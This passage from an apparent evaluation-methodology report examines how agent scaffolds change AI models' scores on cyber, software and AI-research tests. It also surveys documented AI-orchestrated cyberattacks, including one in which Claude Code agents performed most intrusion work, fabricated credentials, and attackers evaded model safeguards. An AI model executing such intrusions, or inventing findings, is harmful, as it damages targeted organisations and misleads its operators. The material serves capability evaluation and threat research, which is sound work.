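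One reason is that the largest gaps tend to involve a weak scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report that, on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, and 34% in the general scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. An evaluator who started from that general scaffold would gain a great deal by searching for a better one, but would probably gain much less if they started from METR's scaffolds.

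Software bugs can have the same effect as a weak design. METR read transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code and Codex had done unusually badly, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Without METR's corrections, both products would have looked worse than they were. The web error in Starace's study halved the apparent gap for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions.

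The effect of a scaffold also depends on the type of task. A scaffold can help an agent that loses track of its work or misreads command output, but it can't easily supply professional knowledge that the model lacks. When Lau and colleagues added banking conventions and formatting guidance to the prompts, scores rose significantly, whereas changing the scaffold had little effect. Partial credit may also have hidden some differences between scaffolds, since a deliverable with a fatal error can still meet many grading criteria.

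Some of the larger gains may come from extra computation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 scored 13.5 points higher than a reference scaffold's 62.9%, but its median input per attempt was 755,000 tokens, compared with 79,000 for the reference. Guo and colleagues took these figures from public submissions, which also differed in prompts and software versions, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the extra input. More tokens don't always help, as METR's test with 32 million showed.

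Specialist scaffolds also tend to produce bigger differences than general ones. Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands are all general coding agents, and both studies of them gave all three much of the same guidance. Vats and Golev used nearly identical system prompts with a shared guide to tasks such as debugging, and Lau and colleagues described the available software and expected way of working in detail. Shared guidance makes the comparison fairer but removes one of the ways scaffolds normally differ. The specialist scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard may contain knowledge of a particular test that a general scaffold lacks.

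Finally, small samples can hide real gaps and create false ones. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, so Vats and Golev could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points. Studies that report the highest score minus the lowest can show a gap where none exists. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 5 points on average. A gap calculated this way can never be negative, so its confidence interval would nearly always exclude zero. Starace's observation that the interval for GPT-5.5's gap excludes zero is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

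An evaluator with a well-tested general scaffold can therefore expect little gain from swapping it for another of similar quality. Better tools, better handling of context or a design that suits the task can add 10 points or more, but the evaluator can't reliably predict which models will benefit. Starace expected a separate planning stage to help with questions that came with attached documents, but found clear support in only one of ten comparisons, and that result disappeared when the spoiled attempts were excluded.

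### Whether the spread shrinks as models improve

If better models depended less on their scaffolds, evaluators could do less scaffold work with each generation. Results on SWE-bench Verified seem to show that dependence shrinking. Guo and colleagues collected published scores on its 500 tasks and found that they varied by 20 points between scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but by only 4.4 points between public scaffolds for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5".

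That last range mixes two models. The lowest score, 73.2%, belongs to Opus 4, and the others belong to the newer Opus 4.5. The comparison for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also included six scaffolds, and a range tends to widen as more scaffolds enter it. It is fairer to separate the models and follow the same scaffolds from one to the next:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
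| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | not listed | 77.6% |

SWE-agent with tools outscores mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. But the stronger models also had fewer failures left to remove. The share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that SWE-agent with tools eliminated fell only slightly, from 22% to 21% and then 17%.

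OpenHands' advantage over mini-SWE-agent appears to fall more sharply, from 5.5 points with Sonnet 4 to 0.8 with Opus 4.5. The 0.8-point gap is based on Opus 4.5's mini-SWE-agent score with extended thinking, 76.8%. At a medium setting the model scored 74.4%, which would make the gap 3.2 points. Anthropic's own scaffold reached 80.9%, the best published result for Opus 4.5 and 4.1 points above its mini-SWE-agent score with extended thinking.

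In other results on SWE-bench Verified, the spread for recent models is not small. Zhang and colleagues cite Epoch AI, a research organisation, which found differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Their own experiment changed GPT-5.4's score by 8.5 points, though it started from a deliberately bare scaffold.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 offers stronger evidence against the claim. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 models had a gap of at least 10. GPT-5 ranged from 33.9% to 49.6%, and the newer GPT-5.3-Codex from 64.7% to 78.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the strongest models in the data and had one of the largest gaps, with scores from 59.4% to 80.2%. Different teams chose to submit these results, so this was not a controlled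 experiment, but the data show no sign that strong models have become insensitive to their scaffolds.

Starace's comparison of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also can't settle whether newer models need less scaffold work. The models differ in both version and size, and all were in use at the same time, so the study compares product tiers, not successive generations. A proper test would run several generations of one model in the same scaffolds, with the same token budgets and reasoning settings, on tasks hard enough that the newest model still fails many. Until someone does this, evaluators have no good reason to assume that a new model needs less scaffold work than the last one.

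## How far scaffold choice moves scores on cyber and AI research tests

On a set of 40 simulated company networks, changing the scaffold raised the same model's successes from 3 networks to 37. No comparison on ordinary tasks found a gap that large. But other cyber tests found almost no effect, and on METR's tests of software and AI research work, one model did much worse in a commercial product than in METR's own scaffold. What the weaker scaffold lacked, and how much of the work the stronger one did for the model, help explain why these results differ.

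### Three comparisons from 2024

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which every model did badly. Meta's researchers judged that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning or running anything. Glazunov and Brand put the models in a scaffold called Naptime, which let them reason, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked automatically whether an attempt had worked.

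The best score on one group of tests, which involve a memory error called a buffer overflow, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. That comparison mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of allowing more attempts, but Glazunov and Brand also reported the two separately:

| Model | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
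| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The scaffold accounted for most of GPT-4 Turbo's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores, but very little of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can chain several tools together reliably. If so, a scaffold can matter more for a stronger model. They also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 just by adding one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability.

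On the second group of tests, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but several things changed at once. Glazunov and Brand had added a more sensitive crash detector, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32. When the baseline also used the detector, Naptime raised the score only from 0.32 to 0.36 on a single attempt, but from 0.42 to 0.76 over 20 attempts. Some of the test programs also had an easy, unintended flaw. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, Naptime raised the score over 20 attempts from 0.32 to 0.55. The scaffold seems to have helped here mainly by making repeated attempts more productive.

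The model in Naptime's baseline could not act at all, so the baseline was not a scaffold in any useful sense. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, started from a working agent loop. It used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks. The test's makers had reported 40% for GPT-4, Google DeepMind had reported 29% for Gemini 1.0, and another team had reached 72% with specially designed interactive tools. Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%.

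Its design was a ReAct loop with a few additions. GPT-4o wrote the thoughts and actions, o1-preview made one plan during each attempt, and the agent had 30 turns and five attempts per task. Turtayev and colleagues also installed software that the model had tried to use, showed it the full history of its actions and made it reply in a fixed format. They then undid these choices one at a time. The agent still solved 78 tasks without the planning step, 77 with ten turns instead of 30, and 73 without the fixed format. A more elaborate design, which explored several lines of action in parallel, did no better than the loop with a plan.

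This result supports the case for a scaffold search, but also the case for a simple scaffold. The first published scores were far too low, and a few weeks of ordinary work was enough to show it. Yet the agent behind the high score was simple, and it beat a more complicated one. Better elicitation does not have to mean more complexity. Palisade's team read the logs, found out what was stopping the model and fixed it, and most of the fixes would suit almost any task. An evaluator could do this work once and then use the improved loop for every model. The work is still necessary, because a loop that nobody has debugged deserves less trust.

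The jump to 95% overstates the effect of the scaffold. Palisade excluded 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. If the team that scored 72% failed all 15, it solved 72 of the other 85, or 85%. The two results also came from different models. Comparing scaffolds on the same model is more informative. GPT-4o solved 50% of the tasks in the original loop, even with ten attempts at each, and 83% in an early version of Palisade's ReAct agent. The original loop also made GPT-4o look weaker than the older GPT-4, with GPT-4o solving 30% of the tasks on a single attempt and GPT-4 solving 47%.

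Turtayev and colleagues suspected that the models had seen some of the answers in training, because agents occasionally submitted the answer to a different task. When they told an agent to submit answers without doing the work, it got nine right, though seven of those seemed easy enough to solve in a turn or two. They could not determine whether the models had memorised answers. Memorised answers would raise the scores more than they would widen the gap between scaffolds, because the model would have them under either scaffold.

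The third comparison used harder tasks. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from professional-level competitions and ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model reflected on its progress before each command. The second removed the reflection, the third gave the model a terminal that kept its state between commands, and the fourth added web search. The terminal and web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o.

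The models in that study could not finish any task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, so its scores are now outdated. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did significantly better than all previous models on 37 of the tasks, whether it had one attempt, ten or 30. The study's finding that a scaffold's effect depends on the model is less dated, since Starace found the same thing on general-assistant tasks with models from 2026.

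### What a small budget buys an attacker

Evaluators usually test a fixed agent, but an attacker can keep improving theirs. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much improvement an attacker could get from eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, which costs less than $36. They gave the attacker no outside help, such as a stronger model or expert advice. The model was the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. They tried five methods:

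- run the agent on the same task more times
- allow more steps in each attempt
- have the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts
- have the model redesign its own workflow, using scores on a development set.

On 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF, the starting agent had a success rate of 0.58. Rewriting the prompt, the best method, raised the rate by more than 40%, to above 0.81. It needed only one extra call to the model after each failed attempt.

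The 0.58 is for a single attempt, however, while the improved agent could try again after a failure. Much of the gain could therefore come from the extra attempts. Researchers measure their effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@5 of 84%, with no change to the model or the scaffold. Wei and colleagues did find that rewriting the prompt beat simple repetition over the same number of attempts, so the scaffold contributed something. With 36 tasks, though, each one is worth almost 3 percentage points, and they tested only one model.

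Whether an attacker can make repeated attempts also depends on the target. An attacker with a copy of a program can try to break it any number of times and knows at once when an attempt succeeds. A live system may lock an account or block the attacker after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore also measured the methods when the attacker has only one chance and must improve the agent in advance. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts and redesigning the workflows both helped, but these methods needed more computing power for their gains. The workflow search, the closest of the five to a scaffold search, was also erratic, because a single score on the development set gave the model little information about what to change.

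Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped. OpenAI had reported results over 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic over 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the seven earlier evaluations that Wei and colleagues surveyed involved rewriting prompts, self-training or redesigning the workflow.

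Scores changed much less when a group of government institutes varied one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested two unnamed open-weight models on Cybench and InterCode, with ten attempts per task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Neither new prompts nor the removal of a single tool had a statistically significant effect. Scores differed far more between benchmarks. One model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on InterCode and 11% on Cybench, and the other in about 57% and 8%.

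The tool test was weaker than it sounds, because the institutes removed the model's direct access to Python or to the command line but left both programs installed on the machine. The models often worked around this, for example by starting Python from the command line. These workarounds used many more tokens. On InterCode, one model used 13 times as many tokens without the Python tool, and the other used 120 times as many. Under a tight token budget, the same change might have made them fail many tasks.

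More tokens did not help these models much either. When the institutes doubled the token budget, one model's success rate on Cybench hardly changed, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. On both tests, returns had begun to diminish before 1 million tokens. Evaluators should be cautious about applying that figure to stronger models, which may make better use of long attempts.

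The number of attempts probably reconciles this exercise with the work of Wei and colleagues. One model had both successes and failures among its ten attempts on 49% of the InterCode tasks, and the other did on 57%. Seah and colleagues averaged over the attempts. If they had counted a task as solved after one success, both models' scores would have risen by much more than the effect of any prompt they tried.

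### When the scaffold does part of the hacking

The gap of 3 networks against 37 comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, in which an attacker has to move through several machines to reach a valuable file or server. In the baseline, Claude Sonnet 4 typed its own commands, guided by a prompt the researchers had written with an expert. With the Incalmo scaffold, the same model chose from five kinds of high-level task, such as scanning a network, and the scaffold translated each choice into commands. The scaffold also kept a record of what the model had learned about the network and could suggest next moves.

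A scaffold succeeded on a network if it reached at least one target in at least one of five attempts, which is a generous measure. Incalmo was still far ahead by stricter measures. It succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, and over the five attempts it reached every target on nine. The baseline did neither on any network. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

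Singer and colleagues then tested Incalmo on ten of the networks with its five high-level tasks replaced by 19 smaller ready-made actions. None of the ten models they tried succeeded on any network. With the high-level tasks restored, every model succeeded on at least six. The scaffold mattered more than the model on this test, since small models in Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models in the baseline succeeded on two.

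That is less surprising because ordinary software, written in advance, carries out most of the scaffold's tasks, drawing on a library of known vulnerabilities. When Singer and colleagues gave all five tasks to language-model agents instead, with a limit of ten interactions per task, the system failed on all three networks they tried. When they gave agents only one of the five, the system could still succeed on all three networks, depending on the task. The 37 therefore reflects both Claude Sonnet 4 and a good deal of human expertise built into the software, and it is little evidence of whether the model could have carried out such an attack alone.

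An attacker could borrow the expertise built into Incalmo, however, because Singer and colleagues have published their code. A stronger objection is that Incalmo may fit the test too well. In its account of the work, Anthropic acknowledges that some of the tools were built with these research scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need to add new ones to threaten real networks. The gap could be much smaller on a network the builders had never considered.

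Newer models have also started to do without the toolkit. Anthropic compared three attempts at one of the simulated networks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with standard tools gave up before finding anything to attack. The same model got past this stage in Incalmo, which identified the weakness for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the weakness itself with only standard tools. By Anthropic's account, Sonnet 4.5 could complete a minority of the networks with those tools. That is still well short of what older models achieved in Incalmo, but within a few model generations, scores in the plain scaffold were no longer close to zero. An evaluator who had seen the Incalmo result could have expected this, because it showed that the models could already plan but were held back by execution.

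### XBOW's claim about GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about as good as its predecessor o3 on capture-the-flag tasks and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. About a week later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) announced in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that the model was far more capable inside XBOW's product, an automated service that looks for security flaws in customers' systems. They reported that the pass rate on an internal benchmark had risen from 55% to 79%, and that the agent broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

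The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the figures do not measure what the title suggests. Both pass rates come from XBOW's own scaffold. The 55% belongs to a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models, and the 79% to GPT-5. If X is XBOW's scaffold and h₀ a plain loop, the announcement gives

S(GPT-5, X) − S(older models, X) = 24 points,

but the claim that the product unleashed hidden ability is about S(GPT-5, X) − S(GPT-5, h₀). De Moor and Ziegler do not report a score for GPT-5 in a plain loop on the same tasks, so nobody can calculate this second difference. OpenAI's results cannot fill the gap because the tasks were different.

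The claim still has some merit. De Moor and Ziegler say that o3 was of little use in their product and that GPT-5 was the best model they had tried, while OpenAI's tests put the two at about the same level. If both accounts are accurate, a difference between the models that barely showed in one setting was large in another, as happened with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench. De Moor and Ziegler suggest that GPT-5 did better in their product because it can write long, correct sequences of commands that combine exploration with the next step of an attack. A scaffold in which this ability helps would favour GPT-5. OpenAI had itself warned that its scores were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

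Later announcements also lack this comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, XBOW (2026) again praised the new model's performance and said that it evaluates models only inside its agent. By then, XBOW was partnering with OpenAI and planned to offer the model to its customers.

### AI research tasks

A hacking scaffold can include ready-made attacks, but the judgement needed for research is harder to build in. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains a rare comparison on tasks of this kind. The model attempted 170 tasks, which included general software work, some cybersecurity and RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. To do well on RE-Bench, an agent has to run experiments and use limited computing power efficiently.

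The model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour in Codex, even though OpenAI named the model after that product. A simple loop with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's scaffold. METR suspects that Codex is designed for a slightly different way of working, and notes that its own scaffold had been through many more rounds of improvement than the simple loop.

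The size of the gap is uncertain because METR could not run the other scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it called the findings preliminary. Its later comparison of Codex and Triframe, with GPT-5, pointed in the same direction but was inconclusive. Even so, a threefold difference could affect a decision, since an evaluator who had used only Codex could have placed this model on the lower-risk side of a threshold such as the one-hour bound METR proposed in 2024.

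METR also checked whether the scaffold was short of tokens. It allowed 32 million per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations, partly because the interface to this model made its scaffold use more tokens for each action. The model made some use of the extra budget, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest. The tasks still left room for a better scaffold to score higher. METR calculated that a hypothetical agent matching the best real agent on each task would have a time horizon of about ten hours. Lucky attempts and perhaps some cheating inflate that figure, so it is only a rough guide to the room for improvement.

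These results cover only scaffolds that METR could run. For those used inside OpenAI, METR relied on the company's statement that it had shared any internal tool or elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this. Its published horizon also combines research problems with ordinary software tasks, so it cannot be used to tell whether scaffold choice matters more for research than for ordinary software work.

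### Biology and the newest models

None of these comparisons involves biology, which is a serious gap because biological weapons are among the main dangers that developers test for. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b included biology, but it mostly varied the model's training rather than the scaffold. The cyber results are a poor substitute because repeated attempts, which produced some of the largest gains in cyber tests, should help much less in biology. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is unusually well suited to automatic improvement because an agent can tell at once whether it has succeeded. Someone who asks a model for ten laboratory plans cannot tell which would work without doing the experiments, and that takes time, equipment and skill.

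Other parts of a scaffold might matter more in biology than in hacking. Many biology tests consist of questions that depend on published research, so good tools for searching and reading could raise scores, as they may have done for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA. This is a guess by analogy. An evaluator who reports a low biology score from a plain loop has no measurement of how much a better scaffold would have added, and should not use a safety margin derived from cyber tests.

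The evidence is also old for this field. The newest models in the comparisons above are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both from 2025, and several studies used models from 2024. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra, which did far better on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle-game benchmark, when the scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning. The effect could be just as large in a long cyberattack, which also requires an agent to remember what it has tried, but results from a puzzle game are not enough to show that.

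Limited access to models is one obstacle to comparing scaffolds. Singer and colleagues could not test GPT-5 or OpenAI's earlier reasoning models in Incalmo because safeguards in the public service stopped the models from carrying out attacks. Such safeguards are desirable, but they mean that only the developer and evaluators with special permission can make the comparison. The security company Irregular had OpenAI's cooperation for the tests in its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In Irregular's newest set of tests, the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware without being told where to look or how to proceed.

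Glazunov and Brand pointed out in 2024 that a large part of security research is finding the right place to look, which a capture-the-flag task hardly tests because the flaw is always there. A scaffold that divides up a large search and keeps track of leads might help little on a short puzzle but a great deal in an attack on an unfamiliar product. To find out, an evaluator with access would have to run the same model on the same targets in at least two scaffolds, a plain loop and a strong specialist one, with equal token budgets and numbers of attempts.

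## What scaffolds attackers have been seen to use

In the cyberattacks that AI developers and security companies have described since August 2025, attackers whose scaffolds are publicly known usually started from Claude Code or a free hacking framework, and many added their own software. Few seem to have built a whole scaffold themselves. This weakens the premise that attackers will use different tools from evaluators, though the published cases are a biased sample. Cyberattacks are also a poor guide to the scaffold that someone planning a biological attack would choose.

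### Claude Code with an instruction file

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a cybercriminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies and healthcare providers, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

The attacker used the ordinary Claude Code product as the scaffold. They ran it on Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testing, and wrote a file of standing instructions, as any Claude Code user can. The file set out preferred methods and ways to prioritise targets. Anthropic considers the file only a guide, because Claude Code still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take.

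An evaluator could easily install the same software, but the instructions would be harder to reproduce because they contained some of the attacker's own knowledge. Anthropic treats the case as evidence that one person with AI can do the work of a criminal team. The case is weaker evidence of what novices can do, since someone who can write detailed attack methods already knows the field.

### The parts of GTG-1002's scaffold

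In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) puts the number of targets at roughly 30 and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The report gives enough detail to separate the scaffold into an ordinary coding agent, common tools and a purpose-built layer:

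- The coding agent was Claude Code, which the attackers ran as several instances working in groups.
- The tools were overwhelmingly open-source programs for security testing, such as network scanners and password crackers.
- The purpose-built layer divided each attack into small tasks for subagents, kept a record across sessions, decided when to move to the next phase and combined the results. It also connected Claude to the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software.

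Anthropic concludes that the custom work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". Although the group had a state's resources, it built on a commercial product and free tools.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. People also chose the targets and decided what to steal. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

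In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis of accounts Anthropic had banned, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) argue that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart. They gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods and several low-risk actors used more. But the score also depends on who the attacker is and how much damage the attack did or could do, so a state-sponsored group that broke into government systems would score highly with almost any scaffold. Neither account compares the full system with plain Claude Code on the same targets, so nobody outside the group knows how much the orchestration contributed.

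Outsiders can't easily check the GTG-1002 account. It names no victims and lists no network addresses or code that other investigators could look for. It bases the 80 to 90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but doesn't explain the calculation. The estimate presumably leaves out the human work of building the scaffold.

An unnamed social media user quoted in The National (2026) made the same complaint about Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, objecting that the company's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. One post is weak evidence, and the objection fits the GTG-1002 report better, because the September report lists network addresses and domains for several cases. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are capable and its monitoring works, so the autonomy figure deserves some caution, but the company has less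 obvious reason to exaggerate how ordinary the attackers' tools were.

### Cases from 2026

In February 2026, Google said attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agents to help them develop malware and tools. By November, its analysts had seen several groups use agent frameworks in live break-ins, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found four more cases between May and August, according to kv.by's summary in Russian, *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*.

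The table sorts the clearest cases, including the two from 2025, by how much of the scaffold the attacker built:

| Type of scaffold | Attacker | What the attacker used | Apparent skill | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified product | GTG-2002 | Claude Code with an instruction file | Knew the field | Anthropic |
| Unmodified product | Indonesian attacker | Claude Code with over 800 add-on "skills", mostly public | Limited | kv.by |
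| Unmodified product | Various users of ARTEX | A free hacking framework | Varied | Help Net Security |
| Added orchestration | GTG-1002 | Claude Code, common tools and a custom layer | State-sponsored team | Anthropic |
| Added orchestration | GTG-20006 | Custom workflows driven by Claude Code skills | High, with suspected links to the Russian state | Anthropic |
| Added orchestration | Attacker of Argentine healthcare organisations | Two Claude Code agents, one to choose steps and one to carry them out | Could build an agent system | kv.by |
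| Added orchestration | Russian-speaking group | Claude Code in a seven-stage workflow | Could build an agent system | kv.by |
| Fully custom | Operator of exploit_agent | A multi-agent framework linked to several models | Could build or run a complex system | Help Net Security |

An attacker can get elaborate orchestration by downloading a framework and using it unmodified. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* explains that frameworks like ARTEX manage groups of subagents, which plan and carry out an intrusion from the first scan to the final objective. In an alert of 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, defence and other sectors.

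Using a product and adding to it are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic found that several operations ran on public frameworks, such as PentAGI, or on modified versions of them. GTG-50020, a financially motivated, Russian-speaking actor, combined an open-source testing platform with its own workflow, which rechecked each finding before accepting it. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* mentions a customised PentAGI system that scanned organisations in Asia from late August to early October.

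Fully custom scaffolds are rarer in the published cases. Google's analysts found one, called exploit_agent, on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The scaffold compared software before and after a security update to find what the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack without human approval. A Google analyst says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case her team had identified in which an attacker automated all of these steps. Google also found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own attack framework, and it describes other custom scaffolds as experiments.

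Some accounts leave unclear what the attackers built their scaffold on. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, had a lead agent distribute work to many subagents and ran thirteen collection agents on a schedule. Anthropic does not name the underlying product. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an operator who connected more than ten AI models to attack tools, directed them through messaging apps and reused instructions across campaigns. The article does not specify whether the connecting software was custom. CyberInsider reports that another attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and ready-made agent instructions to steal login details on a large scale in under six hours.

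### Skill and choice of scaffold

The cases only loosely fit a pattern of novices using a product as it comes and experts building their own scaffold. The Indonesian attacker had limited technical skill and sometimes had to push the model to keep trying, but still compromised several government domains with Claude Code and public add-ons. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, which both had suspected state backing, also relied on Claude Code.

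Only Guru and colleagues report how often attackers used particular tools. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. Attackers who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had similar risk scores. Technical sophistication correlated at just 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. The study does not sort accounts by the software they added, so it does not show how many attackers used Claude Code unmodified.

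More elaborate scaffolds did not always lead to more harm either. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it reported in 2026. GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist who used a public framework and some custom tools, gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. GTG-1002 succeeded against a handful of about 30. These results don't establish which scaffold was better, because the activist's targets, European political organisations, may be much easier to break into than the large technology companies and government agencies that GTG-1002 targeted.

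### Which attackers the reports miss

AI developers mostly see misuse of their own services. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only Claude use, so we cannot apply its finding that 80% of accounts misused Claude Code to attackers in general. If an equal number of attackers ran open-weight models on their own machines without Claude Code, the share would fall to 40%. The finding also excludes attackers Anthropic never detected.

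Security companies have a wider view because they investigate break-ins regardless of which model the attacker used. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and on activity in Gemini. The four campaigns CrowdStrike has published all used Claude Code, which suggests that the product's prominence isn't due only to what Anthropic is positioned to see. But four are too few to estimate how common Claude Code is among attackers.

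Investigators are also more likely to detect familiar scaffolds. The frameworks that Google observed sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. Defenders can search everywhere for the known traces of a public framework, but they have no such description of a private one. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose equal numbers of attackers use public and private scaffolds, and investigators detect 20% of the attacks with public scaffolds and 2% of the rest. About 91% of the detected attacks would then involve a public scaffold, even though only half of the attackers used one. The reports are most likely to miss private scaffolds that are carefully hidden. Google might not have found even exploit_agent if its operator had secured the server.

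Anthropic's 2026 cases probably include more elaborate scaffolds than a random sample would, because Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have favoured busy or careless users. Nobody can tell whether these selection effects cancel out the bias towards public scaffolds.

Counts from outside the developers are also hard to interpret. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, identified by internet address. About 90% first appeared after the software was removed from GitHub. Some may belong to defenders or researchers, and one person may run several, so this is not a count of attackers. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven incidents between November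 2025 and August 2026, but it counts AI systems that escaped containment as well as deliberate attacks. It includes two separate Chinese-speaking operations that used the same agent framework, a further sign that unrelated attackers share tools.

### Implications for the attacker-matched score

The attacker-matched score depends mainly on what attackers can use, and the cases are better evidence of that than of how often they use it. For an unskilled attacker, the set A of available scaffolds now has to include Claude Code with public add-ons, as well as free hacking frameworks. An evaluator who represents this attacker with a chatbot or a plain ReAct loop may underestimate what they could do. The attackers got around model safeguards in all four campaigns CrowdStrike reported, so safeguards are not a sufficient reason to leave commercial products out of A.

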